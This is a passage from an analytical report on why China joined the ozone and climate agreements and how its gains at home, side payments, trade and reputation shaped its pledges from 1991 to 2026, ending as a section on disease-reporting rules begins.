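The narrow version fails for ozone. CFCs do little harm at ground level, so giving them up did not make the air in any Chinese city healthier. If co-benefits had covered the cost, the ministries would not have needed to hold out for foreign money. Methyl bromide is stronger evidence because it is poisonous to people. Phasing it out would have protected farm workers whatever other countries did, yet China waited eleven years over it. The savings on tobacco seedlings were a real co-benefit, but the UNIDO proposal still put the cost of the whole phase-out at about $40 million after subtracting them.

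The broad version fits the ozone case much better. Because the Fund aims to pay the incremental cost, the side payment (S) should roughly equal the cost (C). Any trade penalty avoided (T) would then make joining worthwhile, even if China gave no weight to the danger. In practice S was smaller than C, because thousands of foam workers were in firms that received nothing. Leaders who ratified in 1991 also could not know how long donors would keep paying. Access to refrigerator markets and imported CFCs may have made up the difference. Zhao and Ortolano do not put a value on that trade, so it is plausible but unproven that S and T together exceeded C.

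Neither payments nor market access seems to have been enough alone. Article 4's trade restrictions were in the Protocol from 1987, but China stayed out until there was a fund. The Fund's offer of help with methyl bromide did not persuade China during the 1990s, when the alternatives were uncertain and the trade ban was new or still to come.

One later action fits the broad version poorly. From 2014 to 2019 the Chinese government paid from its own budget to destroy HFC-23, before the Protocol required it to, although the gas does no local damage. The government may have been acting on its climate targets, protecting its reputation or supporting chemical producers that had come to rely on carbon credits.

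Threat recognition, as defined earlier, is a belief strong enough to change policy. Tang's research had that effect on the decision to send observers to Rome, and the officials who spoke of an international duty had evidently accepted the science. The evidence is weaker for ratification, because the same government then refused for years to act on the danger at its own expense. The scientists may still have been necessary, since without them China might have come to the talks later, with less time to shape the terms. Fear of ozone loss also mattered in the countries that financed the Fund. They paid because they wanted China to stop making CFCs, so China's largest domestic gain from the treaty depended on how seriously other governments took the threat.

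## Climate: cleaner air as a local gain

Burning less coal cleans the air in Chinese cities, which giving up CFCs did not do. In 2010 coal supplied 69 percent of China's energy, and air pollution was killing hundreds of thousands of people there a year. A climate agreement that got China to burn less coal would have saved Chinese lives even if every other country had ignored it. If co-benefits alone ever explain China's decision to join an agreement, as the narrow version claims, they should explain it here.

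Most of the harm comes from PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, which can pass through the lungs into the blood. Some leave chimneys as soot, but many more form when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from burning coal react in the air with ammonia, most of it from farms. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Air quality co-benefits of carbon pricing in China* that these sulphate, nitrate and ammonium particles would account for 87 percent of the reduction in PM2.5 from a carbon price.

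Fine particles stay in the air for days or weeks, so people downwind breathe cleaner air soon after a plant burns less coal. Much of the carbon dioxide from coal stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Leaving a tonne of coal unburned also reduces global warming slightly, but China shares that benefit with the rest of the world, and most of it comes decades later.

### From Copenhagen to the joint announcement

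At the United Nations conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, governments failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. China had offered beforehand to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020, a target that let total emissions keep growing. Watt (2015) recalled in *China's efforts on climate deal partly down to its pollution*, an Associated Press report, that some participants complained China and India had blocked stronger global cuts, possibly for fear of slower growth.

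Chinese leaders knew how deadly the air was. Wiener cites estimates of 400,000 to 750,000 pollution deaths a year, which Beijing had wanted the World Bank to remove from their joint report in 2007. The health gain from burning less coal was therefore large before Copenhagen, but it did not persuade leaders to accept a limit on total emissions.

In early 2013 extreme smog covered Beijing and much of northern China. That year 74 cities started monitoring PM2.5, and 71 of them failed the national standard, according to *Performance Evaluation on the Action Plan of Air Pollution Prevention and Control* (2020) by CCICED, a council that advises the Chinese government on the environment. The average concentration was 2.1 times the standard, and around Beijing it was three times. *China Pledges to Tackle Air Pollution with New Plan* (2013), by the American environmental group NRDC, described smog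 as the leading cause of social unrest and blamed it for a 15 percent fall in tourist visits to Beijing.

In September 2013, China's State Council issued the *Air Pollution Prevention and Control Action Plan*. It aimed to cut fine particle pollution (PM2.5) by 2017 by about 25 percent around Beijing, 20 percent in the Yangtze delta and 15 percent in the Pearl River delta. It also aimed to bring coal's share of national energy use below 65 percent, and it barred officials from approving most new coal-fired power plants in those three regions. The plan's opening cites people's health and "social harmony and stability" as the reasons for these measures. The plan sets no target for carbon dioxide.

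Officials had personal reasons to carry out the plan. Junjie Zhang explains in *Why the US and China Should Focus on Air Pollution* (2014) that the plan proposed to make air quality count towards promotion and that the government published monthly lists of the cleanest and dirtiest cities. As far as Zhang knew, greenhouse gas emissions did not count towards promotion. Even so, China's chief climate negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, told a conference in Warsaw in November 2013 that controlling air pollution could slow the growth of greenhouse gases.

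A year later, on 12 November 2014, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama jointly announced climate targets in Beijing. China would aim for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and for non-fossil sources to supply about 20 percent of its energy by then. The United States would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. ACHR News' *US-China Jointly Agree to Cut Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2014) reported that the announcement followed months of talks. The White House said this was the first time China had agreed to a peak.

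A change in domestic gains explains the clean-air plan well. Air pollution was already killing people before 2013, but by then ignoring the deaths had become politically dangerous. Dimitri de Boer, who ran a climate non-profit in Beijing, told Watt that since 2009 the Chinese public had gone from hardly thinking about the environment to ranking it alongside making money. Leaders could therefore come to see a larger co-benefit without the air getting any worse.

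The smog of 2013 cannot have started China's carbon policy, however. *The Shift to Synergies in China's Climate Planning* (Cai, Zusman and Meng, 2023) traces the official interest in controlling greenhouse gases and air pollutants together to a 2011 government white paper. The five-year plan that began that year also included a target for carbon intensity, meaning carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. At most, the smog gave these policies more political support.

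There is less evidence that beliefs about climate damage changed. Jiang Kejun, a researcher at a government energy institute, told Watt that China wanted a deal in 2015 because of its own problems and because the effects of climate change were becoming clearer each year. But the Chinese studies that Wiener thought might change leaders' minds appeared in 2006 and 2007, before Copenhagen, so they cannot explain why China's position changed after it. The 2014 announcement, as printed in China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014), calls climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity", but such a sentence alone does not show that China's leaders recognized the threat.

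Diplomacy best explains when China made the pledge and why it did so jointly with the United States. Earlier in 2014, Junjie Zhang had judged that neither government was willing to cut greenhouse gases at an economic cost, and suggested they begin with cheap measures against soot and methane. After months of talks, each government had a target it could present at home as matched by the other. But the Obama administration had also brought an emissions target to Copenhagen, and China had not responded by pledging to peak its emissions. Most likely, Chinese leaders already wanted to limit coal because of smog, and the talks with Washington then turned part of that policy into an international promise. Because China made the promise alongside an American one, this sequence of events does not establish that cleaner air alone would have been enough.

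### Wiener's advice on persuading China

Wiener had argued the year before Copenhagen that outsiders could best engage China by appealing to its national net benefit. Wiener objected to the main alternative, an appeal to moral duty, because climate policy is so expensive that leaders are unlikely to commit to it against their country's interests. Chinese and American ideas of moral duty may also differ, and a lecture from abroad could revive the Maoist belief that environmentalism is a Western plot to hold China back.

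Wiener also doubted that moral change could come in time, since the power plants China was then building would run for decades. People who treat pollution as a sin also tend to favour rigid rules. Wiener estimated that a flexible system, in which countries trade emission allowances covering all greenhouse gases, could cost roughly 90 percent less than narrow rules without trading.

Cleaner air is one of Wiener's main points, along with the climate damage China would avoid. Some of that damage would occur at home, and some would reach China through its neighbours and trading partners, whose losses could send refugees across its borders or reduce its trade. A leader persuaded by these points would be acting partly because they recognised the climate threat. This separates the argument from the narrow version, though the emphasis on cleaner air sometimes makes the two easy to confuse.

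Wiener thought China might be moving towards a quantitative limit, and hoped for a treaty in 2009. The Copenhagen conference that year didn't produce one, but this did not refute Wiener's argument, which assumed that the United States would act too. Congress had still not passed a climate law. Yet nearly all the reasons on Wiener's list already existed when Chinese negotiators went to Copenhagen, which suggests that leaders do not always act on benefits that analysts can calculate.

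### What the cleaner air is worth

Parry, Veung and Heine (2014), in *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests*, asked what carbon price each of the twenty largest emitters should set in its own interest, ignoring any benefit to the climate. For coal, they estimated how much of a power plant's pollution is inhaled by people living within 2,000 kilometres. They then estimated the deaths caused by this exposure and gave each death a money value that depended on the country's income.

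For China in 2010, domestic benefits would have justified a carbon price of $63 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with almost all of those benefits coming from the health gains of burning less coal. Parry and colleagues cite an American government estimate that a tonne does $35 of climate damage worldwide. On these figures, the pollution emitted with a tonne of Chinese carbon dioxide did more harm locally than the gas itself did globally. A price of $63 would have cut China's emissions by about 17 percent and left the country better off by 0.7 percent of GDP.

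That gain leaves out any harm the carbon price does to the rest of the economy. Higher energy prices discourage work and investment, much as other taxes do. Parry and colleagues found that the average net gain across the twenty countries would roughly double if governments used the revenue to cut other taxes, but would become a loss if they handed it back in equal payments. A trading scheme that gives away its allowances has the same weakness, because it raises no revenue for tax cuts.

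Li and colleagues compared health gains with costs more directly, projecting both to 2030. They linked a model of China's provincial economies to a model of atmospheric chemistry, and used medical studies to estimate how many deaths the changes in PM2.5 would avoid. In their three scenarios, China cuts its carbon intensity by 3, 4 or 5 percent a year from 2015. The slowest rate continues China's earlier commitment, and the middle one is consistent with the pledge to peak emissions by 2030.

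| In 2030 | 3% a year | 4% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions (billion tonnes) | 13.5 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Carbon price per tonne (2007 dollars) | $26 | $72 | $132 |
| Deaths avoided | 36,000 | 94,000 | 160,000 |
| Cost of the policy | $34.7 billion | $125.0 billion | $255.9 billion |
| Health gain, international value of life | $173.1 billion | $464.5 billion | $790.7 billion |
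| Health gain, Chinese value of life | $12.1 billion | $32.6 billion | $55.6 billion |

In the 4 percent scenario, emissions are 24 percent lower than without the policy. They would otherwise have been 11.4 ÷ 0.76, or 15.0 billion tonnes, so the policy avoids about 3.6 billion. Dividing the totals by that figure gives the gain and cost per tonne:

- Policy cost: $125.0 billion ÷ 3.6 billion = about $35.
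- Health gain at the international value: $464.5 billion ÷ 3.6 billion = about $129.
- Health gain at the Chinese value: $32.6 billion ÷ 3.6 billion = about $9.

The average cost is $35, but the carbon price is $72 because it has to be high enough to bring about the most expensive cut.

The international value of an avoided death, about $4.9 million, is the $7.75 million that American regulators use for a statistical life, adjusted for Chinese incomes. At that value, the benefits of cleaner air are almost four times the policy's cost. The Chinese value, about $345,000, comes from a survey in China, and using it reduces the benefits to about a quarter of the cost.

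The number of avoided deaths is also uncertain, but it affects the result less. Li and colleagues estimated that the policy would avoid between 42,000 and 314,000 deaths, depending on which medical study they used. If the health gain changes in proportion, even the lowest count is worth about $210 billion at the international value, well above the cost. Even the highest count is worth only about $108 billion at the Chinese value, which is below the cost.

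The decision rule depends on how much China's leaders valued these lives, and neither figure measures that. The Chinese survey may better reflect how people in China weighed money against risk at the time, but it leaves out the leaders' fear of unrest. The narrow version therefore holds only if leaders valued clean air at several times what the survey implies, which the health studies cannot establish.

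China had also already promised some of these cuts, so the pledge should be judged on the increase from 3 to 4 percent a year. That increase avoids another 2.1 billion tonnes at a cost of about $43 per tonne. The health gain is about $139 per tonne using the international value of a life and $10 using the Chinese value, so the conclusion still depends on which value is used.

The true cost may have been lower than the model suggests, because Li and colleagues left out possible future breakthroughs and new policies on renewable energy and electric cars. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Air quality and health co-benefits of China's carbon dioxide emissions peaking*, pointed to evidence that China's emissions would probably peak before 2030. If China was going to reach the peak early anyway, the pledge required less extra effort and accounted for less of the health gain.

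### Clean air without less carbon

All these estimates compare a carbon policy with no carbon policy. A government that mainly wants clean air has other options, and the 2013 plan used many of them. It required every coal-fired power plant to install equipment that removes sulphur dioxide, and most to remove nitrogen oxides as well. Karplus (2015) points out that such end-of-pipe controls were a core part of the plan and do not reduce carbon dioxide emissions. They slightly increase them, because the equipment uses some of the plant's electricity.

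The plan also called for large-scale production of synthetic gas from coal. Heating homes with this gas makes a city's air cleaner, but making it releases a lot of carbon dioxide. Counting both production and burning, the gas can warm the climate more than the coal it replaces. The plan also required steel, cement and chemical works to leave city centres by 2017, and encouraged the three main regions to replace local coal with electricity from elsewhere. If that electricity comes from a coal plant farther inland, fewer people breathe the smoke, but the carbon dioxide still reaches the atmosphere.

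In a 2015 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Joshua Busby wrote that he and Sarang Shidore expected China to accept much higher costs to clean its air than to protect the climate. They therefore thought outsiders should focus more on whether clean-air policy would cut carbon than on whether climate policy would clean the air. They suggested joint research to show Chinese officials how much carbon dioxide their coal-gas and relocation projects would produce, and a border tax on goods from countries without a sufficient carbon price.

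Filters also weaken the health argument for cutting carbon. Parry and colleagues calculated the $63 figure for China by assuming that coal plants have pollution controls. They got $122 when they used the average for all plants, including those without controls, so equipping the remaining plants would remove about half of the local benefit of cutting carbon. Better filters would remove more. Parry and colleagues acknowledged in the 2015 version that their case depends on governments being unlikely to put a price on the other harms directly.

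A government could get as much clean air from controlling farm ammonia, which comes from fertiliser and manure, as from cutting a quarter of its carbon dioxide. In the 4 percent scenario, the carbon price achieves that carbon dioxide cut and lowers average PM2.5 by 12 percent. Li and colleagues found that holding ammonia emissions at their 2010 level would lower PM2.5 by about another 12 percent.

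Some provinces have strong reasons to prefer filters, which let a coal province like Shanxi keep selling coal. In the 4 percent scenario, Shanxi bears a fifth of the national cost, and Li and colleagues project that its consumption would fall by 23 percent. Guangdong, on the southern coast, has a smaller loss and the largest health gain of any province. These differences help explain the public struggle between central and provincial governments over coal that Dialogue Earth's *Scepticism over China's air pollution plans* described in 2013.

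Since then China's air has become much cleaner, while its carbon emissions have risen. The 74 cities that monitored PM2.5 in 2013 averaged about 73 micrograms per cubic metre. By 2024 the official average for 339 cities was about 29. This fall is much too large to be explained by the different sets of cities. Over the same years China's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from roughly 10 billion tonnes to roughly 12 billion. China cleaned its air mostly by removing pollutants from smoke and by changing where and how it burned coal.

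Carbon emissions would probably have grown faster without the limits on coal, so the two aims did overlap. But China's carbon targets in this period limited emissions per unit of output, and Cai and colleagues argue that officials still need stronger incentives to cut total emissions. For the narrow version, cleaner air should count as a reason to cut carbon only to the extent that China could not have got it more cheaply in other ways. That extent was probably large in 2013, when many plants and boilers had poor pollution controls or none, and it has shrunk as filters have spread. People who live near a coal plant with good filters have less reason to want it closed, so pressure to replace it must increasingly come from elsewhere, including the industries that sell the replacement.

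## Climate: industrial upgrading and energy security

The industries that replace coal and oil have become a large part of the Chinese economy. Carbon Brief's *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth* (2026) estimates that solar power, electric vehicles, batteries and related sectors produced 11.4 percent of China's GDP in 2025, up from 7.3 percent in 2022. GDP grew by 5.0 percent that year. Without these sectors, it would have grown by an estimated 3.5 percent, and the government would have missed its growth target.

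The decision rule depends on the net gain, which these figures overstate. They include railways, dams and nuclear plants, and they count the cost of building a factory as output even if the factory never makes a profit. By late 2025 Chinese firms could make about 1,200 gigawatts of solar panels a year, nearly twice what the world installed, and competition had pushed profits to historic lows. Some of the money and workers would also otherwise have gone to other uses. But local officials often win promotion for fast growth, according to *China, climate politics and COP26* from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The headline figure may therefore matter more to them than profits.

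### From subsidy to export

Chinese solar companies first grew by selling to Europe. Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity from 2000, partly to protect the climate, and in the late 2000s Chinese factories exported nearly everything they made. Local governments offered the companies cheap land, and state banks lent them money. When European governments began to cut their support, Beijing built a market at home, and in 2011 it introduced its own guaranteed price.

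Larger production then brought costs down. Over several decades, the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. After five doublings, a panel costs 0.8⁵, or about a third, of its original price. Early subsidies therefore make later panels cheaper even for buyers who receive no subsidy. *Policies and action*, from Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' climate policies, puts the full cost of power in China at 5.9 to 8.7 US cents per kilowatt-hour for coal, 2.9 to 4.2 for solar and 1.7 to 3.5 for onshore wind.

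China's carmakers had never caught up with foreign firms in petrol engines, and electric cars let them compete without doing so. The central government began subsidising electric vehicles in 2009 and kept its national purchase subsidy through 2022. For several years in the 2010s, a car qualified for the subsidy only if its battery came from an approved supplier, and the big Korean makers were not approved. By 2025, more than half of the new passenger cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrids.

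China now makes about 85 percent of the world's solar panels, 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries and 70 percent of its electric vehicles and wind turbines, according to Climate Action Tracker. REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026) gives slightly different shares of manufacturing capacity, from 64 percent for wind to 80 percent for solar and batteries. In the first half of 2026, exports of electric vehicles, batteries and solar cells rose by 51.6 percent to $118.4 billion, according to Caixin's *China's Green Tech Exports Surge* (2026). The think tank Ember used a wider definition and counted $140 billion, according to Latitude Media's *China's cleantech exports are widening the energy dominance gap*. That was 6.6 percent of all Chinese exports, up from 2.7 percent in 2020. The home market is still larger for most of these products. In 2025 China exported about a fifth of the electric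 vehicles it made.

The distinction between home sales and exports matters for the narrow version. An electric car sold in Chengdu brings China a co-benefit, but the sale of a solar panel in Germany in 2008 depended on German climate policy. Many foreign buyers now choose Chinese panels because they are cheap, so exports depend less on other countries' climate policies than they once did, though they still depend on them somewhat. Export profits therefore fit the broad version better. Unlike cleaner air at home, they also give China a reason to want other countries to keep their climate promises.

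### Imported oil

China mines most of its own coal but imports most of its oil, much of it by tanker through the Strait of Malacca in South-East Asia. Chinese policymakers have long worried about relying on a single narrow passage. Electric cars reduce that risk whether their power comes from wind or coal.

In 2026, the war on Iran disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026*, found that China's oil use fell by 9 percent in the second quarter, and by 16 percent in transport, although people travelled more. Drivers who already had electric cars used them more. Schonhardt (2026), in *EVs drive down China's oil demand as Iran war slogs on*, reported an International Energy Agency estimate that electric vehicles displaced 1.5 million barrels of oil a day in those months, nearly twice what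 the agency had expected. At $100 a barrel, displacing that much oil would save about $55 billion a year. Analysts told Bloomberg that the war had sped up a permanent shift away from petrol and diesel (*Chinese Oil Imports May Never Fully Recover From Iran War*, 2026).

But energy security is also an argument for coal. After power shortages, officials approved many new coal plants from 2022. Chemical companies also use Chinese coal to make plastics that would otherwise require oil, and coal use in that industry rose by 15 percent in 2025. Climate Action Tracker reports that without the chemical industry's increase, China's total emissions would have fallen by about 2 percent that year instead of 0.3 percent. Tu (2026), in *China's energy transition and climate status report 2026*, judges that worries about energy security are shaping China's transition as much as climate ambition is. Whether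 those worries lower or raise emissions depends on whether clean electricity or coal replaces imported oil.

### Which came first

If China's climate commitments created these industries, the gains from them cannot fully explain the commitments. The main dates are as follows.

| Year | Industrial policy | Climate commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A state research programme makes electric vehicles a priority | |
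| 2005 | Renewable energy law | |
| 2009 | Subsidies for solar installations and electric vehicles | Lower carbon intensity by 2020 |
| 2010 | Clean energy and electric vehicles join a list of seven strategic industries | |
| 2012 | Electric vehicle plan to 2020 | |
| 2014 | | Carbon dioxide to peak around 2030 |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing | Paris Agreement adopted |
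| 2020 | Electric vehicle plan to 2035 | Carbon neutrality before 2060 |
| 2025 | | Total emissions to fall by 2035 |

China's industrial plans began well before it promised to limit its total emissions, so those promises cannot have created the industries. The narrow version predicts this order. But the climate regime and other countries' climate policies did help the industries. German subsidies paid for many of the first Chinese solar panels, and many Chinese wind farms sold carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol.

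The industries were also still small when China joined the Paris Agreement. In 2014, fewer than one in 200 vehicles sold in China was electric. The exports of 2026 can't explain a decision made ten years earlier, but leaders could have been acting on gains they expected, and the plans are good evidence that they did expect them.

After 2020, domestic gains and climate pledges influenced each other. The carbon-neutrality pledge surprised even environmental officials, according to the Lowy Institute, and planners quickly began building it into their existing targets. The pledge gave provinces and state companies a reason to expect lasting demand for clean power. The clean-energy sectors nearly doubled in real value between 2022 and 2025. Falling costs and earlier subsidies probably explain much of that growth, but the 2020 pledge produced some of the domestic gain behind the 2035 target.

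### Two American withdrawals

Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. It took effect in November 2020, and the United States rejoined three months later under Joe Biden. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. China remained a member throughout, but its promises and actions during these years are better evidence than its membership.

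Xi Jinping announced the carbon-neutrality pledge at the United Nations in September 2020, while the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was under way. China would aim to stop its carbon dioxide emissions from rising before 2030 and, before 2060, to remove as much from the air as it emits. The United States had made a matching promise in 2014 but did not make one this time. Climate Action Tracker calculated at the time that the pledge lowered projected global warming by 0.2 to 0.3°C, the largest change it had recorded from a single pledge. But later leaders would bear most of the cost, decades after the announcement.

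Xi announced the 2035 target in September 2025, eight months after Trump ordered the second withdrawal. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) gives the terms of both formal pledges.

| | For 2030 (submitted 2021) | For 2035 (submitted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Carbon dioxide peaks before 2030 | All greenhouse gases 7–10 percent below their peak |
| Carbon intensity | More than 65 percent below 2005 | No new target |
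| Energy from non-fossil sources | About 25 percent | More than 30 percent |
| Wind and solar capacity | More than 1,200 gigawatts | 3,600 gigawatts |

In its second pledge, China also says it is "striving to do better" than a 10 percent cut. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *China's New Climate Targets* notes that China was among the first emerging countries to set a medium-term limit on total emissions. Many analysts were still disappointed. Climate Action Tracker estimated that existing policies would cut emissions by 4 to 24 percent between 2025 and 2035 anyway, and it called the target a floor rather than a ceiling. It calculated that China would have to cut emissions by 64 percent from 2024 levels to help limit warming to 1.5°C, or by 41 percent if richer countries did more. Christine Shearer of Global Energy Monitor, which tracks coal plants, said in Energy Tracker Asia's *China 2035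 NDC* that China had missed a critical opportunity to lead.

The wind and solar target is especially easy. China had 1,840 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so it needs to add about 176 gigawatts a year to reach 3,600 by 2035, and it added 430 in 2025. The emissions target may be harder. In Climate Action Tracker's more cautious projection from late 2026, emissions in 2035 are only 5 percent below their peak, although the official target also counts carbon absorbed by forests. China has not said how high the peak was, or will be, and a higher peak would make the target easier to reach.

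China's spending and emissions look more favourable than its pledges. Chinese investment in clean energy reached about $1 trillion in 2025, four times the investment in fossil fuel extraction and coal power. Carbon dioxide emissions have been roughly flat since early 2024. They rose by 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and fell by 1 percent in the second. *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that they fell by 3.1 percent in the third quarter, as both oil demand and coal use declined.

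China therefore did not need American participation to keep participating itself. Either co-benefits or reputation could explain this. The Lowy Institute describes China's continued membership as part of an effort to win influence abroad. Wang (2026), in *Chinese Global Environmentalism*, similarly argues that China uses green development to win acceptance of its power at home and abroad, as well as to find markets for its surplus clean technology. China's persistence does not show which motive explains its behavior, but it is evidence against the idea that China acts only when the United States shares the burden.

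### Coal, finance and trade

China has set numerical targets for wind and solar power, which its companies sell, but has avoided comparable limits on coal. Its 2035 pledge sets no date for ending coal power. *China's 2025 NDC*, by the climate think tank E3G, says the pledge gives a "lenient pass" to energy-intensive industries. At the end of 2025, China had 291 gigawatts of coal power under construction or planned, although its existing coal plants ran at about half their capacity in 2024.

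The government also weakened a promise that was becoming difficult to keep. China had fallen behind on its 2030 target for carbon intensity, and Climate Action Tracker (2025) warned that the next five-year plan would have to be much more ambitious to meet it. The plan, adopted in 2026, called for a 17 percent cut in carbon intensity over five years, which Climate Action Tracker considers achievable without new policies. The government also made two changes to how it measures intensity, both of which make progress look faster. It now counts more emissions from cement production, which is shrinking, and leaves out fossil fuels used as raw material, mostly in the fast-growing chemical industry.

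China plans some tighter climate targets. Eco-Business' *Q&A* explains that a cap on total carbon emissions is due to become the main target after 2030, and Electrek reports that China's latest energy plan calls for coal and oil use to peak by 2030. A cap would once have been a real concession, but it is a much smaller one if emissions have already stopped rising.

China argues that developed countries should provide climate finance, and those countries are supposed to deliver $300 billion a year by 2035. China also contributes, but voluntarily. Its government says it provided and mobilised 177 billion yuan (about $24.5 billion) for other developing countries between 2016 and 2024. Giving voluntarily lets China earn goodwill and support its exporters without accepting a duty to pay. Refusing that duty also fits China's older argument about historical responsibility, so the refusal does not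 show that China considers climate change a small danger.

Trade has become more important to China in the climate talks as its exports have grown. At COP30, the United Nations climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, China and other developing countries opposed unilateral trade barriers imposed in the name of climate policy. They objected mainly to the European Union's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing goods such as steel, cement and aluminium. The final decision scheduled a series of discussions on trade. Joining the Paris Agreement does not exempt anyone from the border charge, so it is not a trade penalty in the sense used here. But importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, which gives China a reason to charge its own factories and keep the money. In 2025 China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium.

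China took much the same position at COP31 in Turkey in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that the head of its delegation, Li Gao, criticised protectionism and called for clean technology to flow freely. The conference ended without an overall agreement. The European Union and Pacific island states rejected the final text because it did not mention fossil fuels, and many poorer countries objected that it did not clearly promise money. China's delegation expressed "deep disappointment", according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026).

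A government seeking domestic gains would take these positions, because open markets and foreign finance for buyers both help Chinese manufacturers. China's interests have therefore changed since the ozone talks, when it wanted money for its own factories.

### Who loses

Coal mining is concentrated in a few inland regions such as Shanxi and Inner Mongolia. A miner in Shanxi gains little from a battery factory on the coast, and the local government loses tax revenue when a mine closes. The Lowy Institute calls the threat of job losses and unrest in coal regions a major obstacle to faster cuts. Oil companies are also losing business. *Peak oil* (Xue, 2026) reports that officials at the state oil company CNPC now say China has too many refineries.

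The electricity market protects coal plants. Long-term contracts require many of them to supply fixed amounts of power at agreed prices, so they have little reason to cut output when the wind blows. Grid operators then turn away cheaper wind and solar power, which is the main reason emissions rose in early 2026. Coal plants also receive payments for being available, even when they do not run. Ember's *China's coal shift from baseload to backup is nearly complete* presents these payments as support for coal's new role, which is mainly to cover gaps in other supplies. That role could reduce emissions, but the payments also help unprofitable plants stay open.

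Heavy industry gets similar protection. The carbon market has no binding cap and most of its allowances are free, so it puts little pressure on steel mills. China wanted electric furnaces to make up 15 percent of its steelmaking capacity by 2025, but the share stayed near 10 percent. Steel emissions fell mainly because builders needed less steel.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from resistance by the losers. In 2021 the party's environmental inspectors publicly criticised the National Energy Administration for failing to bring coal power into line with national guidelines, which suggests a real conflict. But national leaders also fear blackouts and may want the spare coal plants themselves. Since June 2025 they have made new wind and solar projects compete on price with coal in markets that often favour coal, and solar investment fell in the second half of that year. Policy has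 not always favoured clean energy, despite its share of economic growth.

But coal interests may be weakening. According to Semafor's *Coal plateaus in China amid electrification surge* (2026), Ember found that coal power had stopped growing in 17 of 26 provinces and regions. Planning documents from 2026 also suggest that new coal plants will face stricter approval. If coal companies lose influence as their sales decline, China could make stronger pledges in the future even if its leaders' fear of climate change stays the same.

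### Floods, heat and rising seas

Chinese leaders also cite the danger of climate change itself. The country faces drought, floods and rising seas, and hotter summers threaten its harvests. The Lowy Institute notes that China's political elite appears aware of these risks and, unlike many American politicians, has not been swayed by climate sceptics. After floods in the Himalayas in 2026, environment minister Huang Runqiu called climate change "a real risk facing humanity today".

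Many officials very likely believe this, but it is harder to tell how much the belief changed policy. In October 2021, floods displaced more than 1.76 million people in Shanxi and contributed to power shortages across the country. The government responded to the shortages by approving more coal plants. A country that fears extreme weather can build flood defences and backup power, which protect it whatever other countries do, without cutting its emissions.

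China produces more than a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide, so its own cuts prevent more climate damage than most countries' cuts would. Chinese leaders who take the forecasts seriously therefore have some reason to act even if other countries do not. That may have helped persuade them to support clean energy when it still cost more than coal. China's clean-energy subsidies alone cannot show whether it did, because a government that wanted only new industries and less imported oil could have paid them too.

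A better test is a promise that costs Chinese companies money and doesn't clean China's air. In September 2021 Xi promised that China would stop building coal plants abroad. Chinese equipment makers and construction firms stood to lose orders, and no one paid China to give them up. The loss was limited because many countries were already cancelling coal projects, but domestic gains still explain the promise poorly. Wang describes the promise as China belatedly joining a global trend, which removed a major contradiction between its overseas investments and its climate commitments. Reputation therefore explains the promise better than threat recognition does, especially since China went on to approve record numbers of coal plants at home.

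## Disease: public health and the cost of reporting outbreaks

When doctors in Guangdong stop an outbreak early, the first lives they save are in Guangdong, whatever other countries do. This report counts the avoided infections as China's own share of the harm avoided (H in the decision rule), not as a co-benefit, although they resemble one. Protecting people from infection is the purpose of disease rules, whereas cleaner air is a by-product of climate policy.

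In the climate case, H depended on everyone's emissions, which helped to separate it from the benefit of cleaner air. With disease, China secures much of H by its own efforts. A government that fears epidemics would train doctors, build laboratories and accept international rules that require these steps, but so would one that only wants a healthy workforce. We therefore can't infer the motive from either membership or health spending.

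China's motive for joining health agreements should affect how it behaves when it has to report an outbreak to other countries. Chinese hospitals can isolate patients without informing the World Health Organization (WHO). A warning mainly helps people abroad, and China can lose tourists and export orders by giving one. A government that cared only about gains at home would build laboratories but keep quiet whenever it expected a report to hurt the economy. A government that feared epidemics would at least want to know about outbreaks itself, and it would have some reason to warn others because a disease that spreads abroad can come back.

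### Grants, laboratories and open borders

China also benefited from international health cooperation in ways that had little to do with stopping the next epidemic. It received money from the Global Fund, which has financed programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries since 2002. Yanzhong Huang, a specialist in Chinese health policy, studied the Fund's work in China with Jia Ping, who founded a Chinese group that monitored it. They count more than $805 million in payments from 2003 to 2012, of which 46 percent went to tuberculosis programmes (Huang and Jia 2014).

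The Fund's money came to about $80 million a year. China's central and local governments spent 229.7 billion yuan, or roughly $30 billion, on public health in 2007, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010). The Fund's contribution was about 0.3 percent of that. The Fund did not ask China to accept the epidemic rules in return, so the money was not a side payment for joining them.

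The end of the grants still helps test whether Chinese action depended on foreign money. The Fund stopped renewing grants to the better-off developing countries in the G20 unless their disease burden was extreme. Huang wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that China lost about $880 million in renewals it had expected for 2012–16 and turned down transitional funding. The Fund formally closed its Chinese portfolio at the end of 2013, although Aidspan, which follows the Fund's work, reported that two grants were still running in 2014.

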